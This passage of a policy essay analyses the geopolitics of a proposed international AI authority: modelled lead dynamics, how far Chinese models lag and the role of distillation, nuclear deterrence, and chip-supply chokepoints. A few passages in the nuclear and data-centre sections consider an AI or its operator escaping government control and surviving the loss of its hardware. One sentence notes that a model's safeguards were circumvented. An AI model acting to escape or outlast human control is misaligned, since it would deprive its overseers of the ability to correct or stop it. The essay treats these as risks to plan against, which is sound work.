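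The simulations are more informative about what causes extreme leads. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *a*. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have drawn a positive value, so nearly four in five of those reached that gap, compared with about one in 18 of the rest. A follower should therefore worry most about whether the leader's AI is speeding up AI research faster than others can copy the results. A leader that is merely rich and well supplied with chips is much less likely to get so far ahead within 20 years.

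Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting when the leader was already five times as rich. He compared two strategies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's advanced chips and slows its hardware expansion and research. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

| The follower's strategy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
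|---|---|---|
| Weak full-stack denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium full-stack denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting sooner helped. With an intelligence explosion, if the follower acted very early, strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases. When denial at the fivefold gap failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years.

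Part of the large difference between 11.5% and 92.8% comes from how the model is set up. Strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, so it can reverse an intelligence explosion only if *a* started below 0.06. A measure that stopped the leader's research, such as a working shutdown switch, would have a much larger effect. The 92.8% figure is also based on only about 80 runs, because few runs reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion.

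The model fits an AI authority imperfectly. Countries cannot switch blocs, and Sytsma notes that he left out alliances and political responses. The model therefore cannot represent the balancing that Waltz expected, which might begin long before a fivefold gap. Its feedbacks also never weaken. Sytsma observes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but remain finite instead of growing forever. He also assumes that AGI can replace all human labour and remains under control.

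Full-stack denial would also be harder for a coalition than the simulations suggest, because under a plan like MacAskill's the authority, not the coalition, would restrict chips and research. A coalition could use the strategy only if it controlled something the authority's data centres needed.

### How far behind are today's followers?

Current measurements show how quickly developers can match a leading model through copying and independent research, but they cannot show what would happen after an intelligence explosion. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. By this measure, American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

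Other estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind American models. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the questions it answered correctly, adjusting for difficulty, and then looked for an American model of similar ability. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag was only about two months. CAISI's figure is probably the better one, because it committed to its tests in advance and some were private, so developers could not have prepared for those. However, CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer.

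Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

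Such percentages depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Strong models all score near the maximum on an easy test, which hides most of the difference between them.

The gap also varies by field. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models at one kind of web programming, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test of 41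 software flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. A coalition that feared cyberattacks by the authority would care much more about these results than about web programming.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run them, show how quickly capabilities can reach countries with no frontier developer. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with an October 2025 estimate of three months. But the gap also averaged eight index points, which the frontier would take about seven months to cover at its recent speed. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at irregular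 intervals, so the measured lag depends on whether one compares a follower with the nearest better model, the nearest worse one, or a smooth trend.

Diffusion has therefore kept followers within months of the leaders for several years, which counts against the idea that a lead in AI must keep growing. But the gap in capability can widen even when the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since models that reason at length appeared in late 2024, compared with six points a year for models that do not. Followers have had to speed up to stay seven months behind, and that lag amounts to about eight points at the faster rate, compared with 3.5 at the slower one.

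The frontier has risen in a straight line since then, so the index does not yet show the continuing acceleration that Davidson describes. But the index measures performance on tests, which may be a poor guide to growth in economic output. These comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released, so the true lag behind the best existing AI is longer.

### How much of the catching up is copying?

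One important form of diffusion is distillation, in which developers ask a stronger model many questions, keep the most useful answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. They can use a single expensive answer many times.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents to find out how common distillation from US models is in China (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train an Alibaba model. The documents show that distillation has since spread from universities to industry. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and does not remove the need for advanced chips.

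American companies say that some distillation is organised deception. According to Caixin Global (2026), in February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, US agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, a competing model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyberattacks than at other tasks.

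Sources disagree about how much of the catching up depends on distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side has an interest in its own account. Both could be partly right, because a developer needs good engineers to make use of the answers it collects through distillation.

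Chinese developers have had access to American models throughout this period, so the measured lag does not show how well they would do without that access. The United States is now restricting both chips and distillation, which may provide a clearer test. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Even if that happens, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

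### If the authority released nothing

All of these measurements were made while several companies were competing to sell their best models. An AI authority could keep its models to itself. Nobody could then distil them, and researchers elsewhere would no longer have published models to build on. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on distillation become dependent on others' breakthroughs. Followers would soon slow down if Washington is right about the importance of distillation. If the two people who spoke to Reuters are right, followers would lose some speed but could keep improving their models, as long as the treaty and their supply of chips allowed it.

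Sytsma's upper limit for *a* assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after others copy it. If secrecy raised this share to a half, the limit would double to about 1. Without other feedback, the technology gap, measured as a logarithm, would then double about every eight months instead of every 17.

Secrecy would not stop all of the authority's knowledge from spreading. Its staff would come from many countries and might eventually go home. Spies could steal the model weights. Knowing that something is possible also helps other researchers, as the announcement of o1 showed. If the authority suddenly produced a new drug or a much better battery, foreign researchers would learn that the problem had a solution and might be able to analyse the product.

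An authority that released nothing would earn little from its AI and learn less from how people used it, so it would lose some of the feedback that could widen its lead. In Sytsma's model, this weakens the routes to dominance that depend on deployment and reinvestment. The authority would have to rely on using its AI internally to improve its AI. Complete secrecy may therefore be self-defeating unless an intelligence explosion is possible, which is when secrecy is most dangerous.

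"Intelsat for AGI" would give countries in good standing cheap but restricted access, a middle course between secrecy and open sale. The authority could let them use a model for medicine or engineering while refusing questions about AI research, and could watch for the patterns of use that distillation requires. Davidson doubts that a government would block such sales, partly because it would lose customers to a less cautious competitor, but the authority would have no competitors.

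Governments would also find it harder to measure the lead. CAISI could compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with its American competitors because it could run them all. If the authority kept its best models in its own data centres, outsiders would have to guess how far behind they were, and therefore whether it was still safe to wait. Members would need the right to have unreleased models tested by people the authority did not choose.

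A treaty could instead require the authority to publish each model after a fixed delay, such as a year. Other countries would then never be much more than a year behind in software, provided they had the chips to run the models. If efficiency kept doubling every six months, as it does today, the authority's newest software would be about four times as efficient as the version it had just published. If automated research made progress four times as fast, the newest software would be 256 times as efficient. A shorter delay would narrow that gap, but it would also give everyone dangerous capabilities sooner, which the authority would exist partly to prevent.

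## Would nuclear weapons still restrain the authority?

A coalition that fell far behind the authority in AI might still be safe if some of its members had nuclear weapons. These weapons have protected states much weaker than their enemies, but they could protect the coalition only if the authority's AI did not make them useless.

### Why a weak state can deter a strong one

North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and about 7% as many as the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power, unless another protected it. Nuclear weapons now make North Korea quite secure against invasion. An army normally has to defeat the enemy's forces before it can threaten their cities, but a country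 with nuclear missiles can destroy cities even if it is losing the war.

The weaker state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, if some of its weapons would survive the attack and reach their targets. It does not need an equal arsenal. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms control negotiator, notes that Britain and France built enough weapons to get through Moscow's missile defences and did not try to match its numbers.

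Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size and skill. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A government facing conquest would accept a very high risk, but a government facing slightly worse terms for AI services would not, and its opponent would know this. Nuclear weapons are therefore much better at deterring invasion than at deterring slower forms of domination.

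To invade a nuclear-armed state safely, an attacker would have to destroy its weapons before launch, stop the launch order or shoot down the missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers and make an effective missile shield possible. That could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power.

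### Finding the weapons

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. States had protected these forces with reinforced silos, concealment and large numbers. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of the article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Two warheads with a 90% chance each would have a 99% chance of destroying the silo if their failures were independent. The defender could still launch its missiles on warning of an attack, but it would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

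Mobile missiles are harder to destroy because the attacker has to find them first. Russia and China carry some of theirs on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels and under bridges. AI could search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts, which would reduce the area an attacker had to bomb. MacDonald (2021) calculated that tracking the trucks by radar would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani mentioned countermeasures such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and weapons that destroy satellites.

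*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that such systems are expensive mainly because designing and testing them takes skilled work, which AI could do. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. MacDonald's radar satellites would then cost a few tens of billions of dollars. But the attacker would still have to tell real trucks from decoys, and the decoys would also be cheap.

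Submarines are harder still to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of the sea surface. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) doubts this would be enough, because any algorithm can learn only so much from noisy data that the defender is deliberately falsifying. Sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home, which helps Russia and China protect submarines that patrol close to their coasts. Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

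Sanchez (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. Pimpale is more worried, and suggests that radar satellites could spot submarines' wakes, lasers could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres, and underwater drones could then follow them. But Sanchez also examined sensors in space and found no real improvement from them.

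Stefanick and Sanchez make the stronger case about technology that already exists or is in development. Their forecasts are less reliable if AI can do decades of research in a few years. Stefanick also assumes that Russia and China will improve their sensors and data processing at about the same pace as the United States. A monopoly on frontier AI would undermine that assumption, because defenders would have to design countermeasures with weaker AI than the attacker's.

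### Stopping the order to launch

A government that could not order a launch could lose its deterrent even if all its weapons survived. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy called cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Even a short delay in launching could give an attacker more time to find submarines and missile trucks.

Such an attack faces several obstacles. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and nuclear powers generally keep duplicate networks that run on different software. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons are not on a network, so hackers cannot reach them directly, although hackers might reach the systems that carry launch orders. An attacker also could not rehearse on the real network, because the other side might mistake the rehearsal for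 the start of a war.

Governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system, known as Dead Hand, that was meant to trigger retaliation if it detected that the leadership was gone. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points out that large constellations of small satellites could make command harder to disrupt by replacing the few large satellites that now provide warning and communications. But similar constellations could also help an attacker find mobile missiles.

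Goldstein and Salib think frightened governments might let more people order a launch, or might build more automatic systems. Either step would make the deterrent harder to disable but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), governments might even leave the decision to launch to AI, because automated warfare would give people less time to think. If the authority supplied that AI, the government would be trusting its opponent with its deterrent.

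### Shooting down the missiles

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, the defence has to detect it, predict its path and hit it. The missile may also release decoys that cost less than the interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment.

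Pimpale thinks AI could make defence affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But 1,600 interceptors would still cost $160 million, so cheaper interceptors would not be enough unless each one could also cover a much larger area.

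A nuclear state also has alternatives to missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small nuclear weapons into an enemy's country in advance, perhaps along the same routes as illegal drugs. The authority's AI would have to stop these delivery methods too before an attacker could feel safe.

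### How many weapons would arrive?

An attacker could combine these methods. Suppose a first strike has a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and defences stop half of those that remain. Each weapon then has a 5% chance of arriving, so on average five would arrive. If each weapon's chance is independent of the others, the probability that none arrives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The table shows how this chance changes with the size of the arsenal and the quality of the attack.

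| Chance of stopping each weapon | None of 10 arrives | None of 100 arrives | None of 300 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

But whether one weapon survives may depend on whether others do. Suppose a country keeps its 100 weapons on four submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine before it can fire. On average, five weapons still survive, but there is an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that none do.

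Disabled command could affect the whole arsenal at once. If there is a 20% chance that a cyberattack prevents every launch, and the original odds apply otherwise, the chance that no weapon arrives is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.006 ≈ 0.205.

The average number of arriving weapons falls only from five to four, but the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.6% to more than 20%.

An attack can also fail because a single error affects the attempt to stop every weapon. An attacker that could stop each of 100 weapons 99.9% of the time would have a 90% chance of escaping retaliation. If there were also a 20% chance that decoys had fooled its entire tracking system, that chance would fall to about 72%. In practice, the attacker would not know any of these numbers. Fearon argues that even AGI could not estimate them reliably, because thousands of steps would have to work together and nobody could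 test them in advance.

Experts also disagree about whether the attack would have to be perfect. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, so destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An attacker that took this view might accept odds that would deter others.

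### Whether defenders would have time

Most countermeasures take time to put in place. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). The United States formally began building the first of a new class of missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. Generous, Cook and Pruet recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that one discovery cannot defeat them all, but admit that this could start an arms race. Kimball notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to expand their deployed arsenals.

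Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on whether AI creates new military advantages faster than other states can respond. Rivals would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit, but they might not notice that AI had become much better at interpreting data the attacker already collected. However, he also pointed out that armies are slow to adopt new technology, and that a leader might refuse to risk the country's cities on a computer's prediction.

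*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly buy time, which is useful only to a state that can develop its own AI. According to the paper, China could therefore probably keep its deterrent secure against the United States, while Russia and the smaller nuclear powers would eventually fall too far behind. If China joined an AI authority and closed its frontier programme, its position would become more like Russia's. However, a state without frontier AI could still make an attack riskier by hiding missile trucks under netting or building decoys.

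### Whose weapons, and against which targets?

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States and Britain would be founding members of "Intelsat for AGI". If the other eight founders opposed Washington, their only nuclear weapons would be Britain's. These are all on submarines, and the missiles come from a stock shared with the US Navy. Most of the other founders rely on American nuclear protection, which would be useless in a conflict with the United States.

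A coalition could seek help from France, China or Russia, but these countries might not risk their own cities to protect another country's rights under an AI treaty. Goldstein and Salib give the example of Ukraine. The United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear weapons over the invasion, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk retaliation. An outside power's nuclear threat would be more credible if the authority endangered that power's own survival.

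The coalition would also have to decide what to threaten. The authority's data centres would be on its founders' soil, so a nuclear strike on them could hit a coalition member or a neutral country whose help the coalition needed. A member with a data centre on its soil could try to close it without using nuclear weapons.

Nuclear threats would work best if the authority were still controlled by the American government, which has a population to protect. They would work less well on managers or AI systems that no longer obeyed any government. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that AI might accept the loss of almost all its hardware if the surviving copies could rebuild. Generous and colleagues also doubt that threats of retaliation would deter an AI outside human control.

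### Losing independence gradually

The authority might never give a nuclear state a clear reason to retaliate. It could lower the legal limit on national AI research, then demand more intrusive inspections, then refuse to let the country's armed forces use its models. Few governments would start a nuclear war over any one of these steps, but together the steps could leave a country unable to resist the next demand.

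Goldstein and Salib expect a similar pattern in the use of force. A state with much better AI could win wars in countries that its nuclear rivals cared about but would not risk destruction to defend. If the United States fell behind China, for example, its nuclear weapons could still protect American territory but probably could not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The authority could also pull ahead just by growing faster, as in Davidson's model, and its rivals would have no act of aggression to respond to.

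Winter-Levy is more optimistic about nuclear states' ability to resist pressure. He notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited influence over Russia. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and have had little success coercing it. But nuclear weapons do not fully explain this, since North Korea was already resisting American pressure before its first nuclear test in 2006. Russia and North Korea also did not depend on the United States for the computer systems that ran their governments and economies, whereas a member of an AI authority might depend on the authority for such systems.

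The threat of retaliation might still slow the authority, because nobody can be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear state. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a leader might endure severe pressure and then react violently to a minor insult. A cautious authority would therefore avoid obvious humiliations and leave time between its demands. The slower pace would give the state more warning, but not necessarily a better way to respond.

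### If the founding agreement reduced arsenals

The founders might want to reduce nuclear weapons in the same treaty. This could reduce accidents and hostility, but also make a disarming strike much easier. If each weapon had a 95% chance of failing to arrive, cutting an arsenal from 100 to 10 would raise the chance that none arrived from 0.6% to 60%. Lieber and Press warned in 2017 that reductions were becoming more dangerous because the sensors and conventional weapons that could help destroy an arsenal were still improving. An AI authority might improve them much faster.

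Transferring the weapons to the authority would be even riskier. The authority would gain the physical force that Emery-Xu and colleagues thought an AI monopoly might lack, and its members would give up one of their few means of resisting it.

A safer agreement would let nuclear states keep forces that could survive an attack, and would forbid the authority from working on ways to find or disable them. The agreement could also limit radar satellites and missile interceptors. Pimpale doubts that a leading state would accept limits that helped only its rivals. The founding negotiations might be an exception, because the leader would be asking those rivals to give up frontier AI in return. Inspectors could count satellites and interceptors, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the authority's AI was searching old sonar recordings for submarines.

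## Could the authority run without its members' chips, energy and land?

An AI authority would run on chips from a handful of companies, in buildings on its members' land, with electricity from their grids. Few governments would risk nuclear war over inspections or voting shares, but many could switch off a substation or refuse to ship a machine. Control of these supplies would give members power over the authority only if a cutoff hurt it before it could find a replacement.

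### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states turn trade into power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a new user gains most by joining the hub with the most users. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

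One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US government obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

The AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear industry's. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control because they could help make weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield wants to use this concentration to enforce a treaty allowing only countries that accept international safeguards to import the most advanced chips. An AI authority could use the same chokepoints against a disobedient member. But the companies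 would still be on some state's territory, and that state could use them against the authority.

### The chain from design to electricity

American companies design most AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's chips made up more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, accounted for about 6% of the chips sold that year.

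To make the most advanced chips, factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, notes that the machines contain critical American parts. Washington has threatened to cut off those parts to press the Dutch government to refuse export licences for China.

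One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Estimates for advanced chips more broadly vary with what they count. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chipmaking at about 90%, while Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but Späth expects it to keep its most advanced processes in Taiwan, because the world's dependence on the island gives China more to lose from an invasion.

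An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called packaging. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC essentially controls the main packaging method too.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so a data centre needs constant electricity and cooling. It also needs cables to reach its users. The host country's utilities and telecom companies usually provide the power, water and connections.

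| Link | Who controls it in 2026 | How soon a cutoff would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia has over 66% of capacity in use) | Years, because factories could keep making existing designs |
| EUV machines | Netherlands (ASML makes all of them), with American parts | Months or years, as installed machines ran short of spare parts |
| Fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC has about 90% of advanced production) | About 16 weeks |
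| Memory | South Korea and the United States (three companies make most of it) | At least 8 weeks |
| Packaging | Taiwan (TSMC has nearly all of it) | About 8 weeks |
| Data centres | United States (72% of AI compute since 2022), China (about 10%) | At once |
| Electricity | The host country | At once, or when backup fuel ran out |
| Cooling | The site's operator and the host's water supplier | Minutes if the equipment stopped, longer if only the water did |
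| Networks | The host's telecom companies and the owners of undersea cables | At once for outside users, though computing inside could continue |

The figures in weeks come from Epoch AI, which estimates that factories make an AI chip's processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. The other times are rough judgements. If TSMC's factories stopped today, chips already in production could keep arriving for almost four months, but a ban on shipping finished chips would take effect immediately.

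Neither Taiwan nor China would be a founder of "Intelsat for AGI". According to Späth, China refines about 90% of the world's rare earth elements, which are used in chips and other electronics. He adds that the United States can put pressure on ASML because the Netherlands relies on American security and parts, but it has no similar hold over Chinese refineries.

A coalition that controls one indispensable link in the chip supply chain can stop the authority from getting new chips, but it would need every such link to make its own. If the United States stayed with the authority, it could withhold chip designs and the American parts in ASML's machines from the coalition. Both sides would then struggle to get advanced chips, and the side that already had more would stay ahead.

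A general breakdown would also hurt some countries more than others. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A coalition that relied on China might therefore find a long embargo harder to endure than its opponent would.

### Stocks and flows

A chip embargo cuts off the new chips that arrive each month but leaves the authority with the chips it already has. Even an embargo that looks devastating may therefore take years to weaken it.

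Suppose an embargo cuts the authority off from all new chips, and 10% of its remaining chips fail each year. After three years it still has 0.9³, or 73%, of its original fleet. If better software doubles what each chip can do every year, the fleet's effective capacity is 0.73 × 8, or 5.8 times what it was when the embargo began. The authority would nonetheless be weaker than it would have been without the embargo.

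Suppose a coalition keeps the factories, starts with a tenth as many chips as the authority and doubles its stock every year. After three years it has 80% of the authority's original number, slightly more than the 73% the authority still has. But if the coalition's software improves by only 50% a year, its effective capacity is 0.8 × 1.5³, or 2.7, which is less than half of the authority's 5.8.

The example assumes that all chips are equally good, that nobody can repair a failed one, that both sides have enough electricity, and that neither attacks the other. The rates are invented, but measured rates can replace some of them.

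The failure rate is about right. Meta recorded 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* puts this at about 9% a year, or 27% over three years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a higher rate of one failure per chip every 50,000 hours, or about 18% a year. That almost exactly matches the rate of interruptions of every kind in Meta's run, so it probably includes software and network faults. Even 9% may overstate permanent losses, because some chips work again after a restart or repair. But Tom's Hardware expects older chips to fail more often.

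The assumption that software efficiency doubles every year may be too cautious. The Multi-Sovereign proposal estimates that it triples. At that rate, even with 9% of its chips failing each year, the authority would have about 20 times its original effective capacity after three years. But researchers discover better methods partly by running large experiments, so progress might slow if the authority's chip fleet stopped growing.

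The coalition's stock of chips could grow much faster than in the example. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, each year's new chips would provide 1.5 times as much capacity as all earlier chips together. The table shows how soon a coalition that received all the new chips would pass the authority in raw hardware. The calculation starts with the world's AI chips divided ten to one in the authority's favour, and each side loses 9% of its chips a year.

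| Factory output after the break | Time until the coalition has more hardware |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5 times a year | 7 months |
| Stays at its level on the day of the break | 9 months |
| Falls to half that level | 18 months |
| Falls to a quarter of that level | 34 months |

If the factories stopped completely, the ratio would stay at ten to one. The outcome therefore depends on whether the coalition could keep them running without American designs, software and parts.

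The shortest times are also unrealistic because the coalition would have to power the chips. AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. To match the authority within months, the coalition would need to find a similar amount of electricity and build the data centres to use it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes energy as the main limit on new data centres everywhere except China, so a coalition without China could have more chips than it was able to power.

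### American controls on China

The best evidence about a chip embargo comes from the American controls on China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it restricted some chipmaking equipment earlier. Huawei, China's largest chip designer, has had to build a supply chain without TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

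The controls have only partly worked. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute. Chinese companies have also used advanced chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres.

On 19 November 2026, a new US rule began requiring licences for large-scale rental of this kind. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, usually leaves six months between major releases. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to finish and release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but one of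 the newspaper's sources said the rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These reports rest on anonymous sources, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast. American companies have also made distillation harder, which had already delayed Z.AI's model. But The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives a similar account of the combined effect. Developers would also have little reason to change their plans if the lost computing power were easy to replace.

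Z.AI has also tried to do more with its existing hardware. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says its new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. An authority under embargo could look for similar savings, and it would have better AI to help find them.

The rental rule hurts suppliers too. The Business Times reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Members that cut off an AI authority would likewise lose an important customer, and might also lose access to its models.

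The Chinese case is therefore evidence that denying a developer chips slows it down, but not that it stops it. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite four years of chip controls. An AI authority would also be in a much better position than Moonshot at the start of an embargo, because it would own the largest stock of chips in the world. Moonshot is vulnerable partly because it rents computing power, and a developer that rents has none left when the owner withdraws it.

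### Cutting the power or taking the site

A government with one of the authority's data centres on its territory can put part of the authority's stock of chips out of use at once, without waiting for them to wear out. It can order the grid operator to disconnect the site, stop fuel deliveries to the backup generators, or send police to take over the building.

If the eight smaller founders of "Intelsat for AGI" seized the sites on their territory, the authority would lose half of its computing capacity in a day. A chip embargo would take more than seven years to do the same if 9% of the authority's chips failed each year. A seizure could also give the eight governments as many chips as the authority had left, whereas cutting the power would only stop the authority from using the chips. Eight of the nine founders could also unlock the encrypted model weights, if that safeguard worked.

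The Acheson–Lilienthal Report sought this protection by spreading atomic plants among countries. It would be less certain with data centres, because the authority might be able to disable its chips remotely or erase the models before the police reached them. The new owners would also need engineers who could run the site.

A legal order might be enough to shut the AI down if the operator still obeyed the law. Rhodium Group describes how Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch, after somebody found a way around its safeguards and US export controls forced a shutdown. An operator that had decided to defy its members would ignore such an order, but it could not run the AI without electricity.

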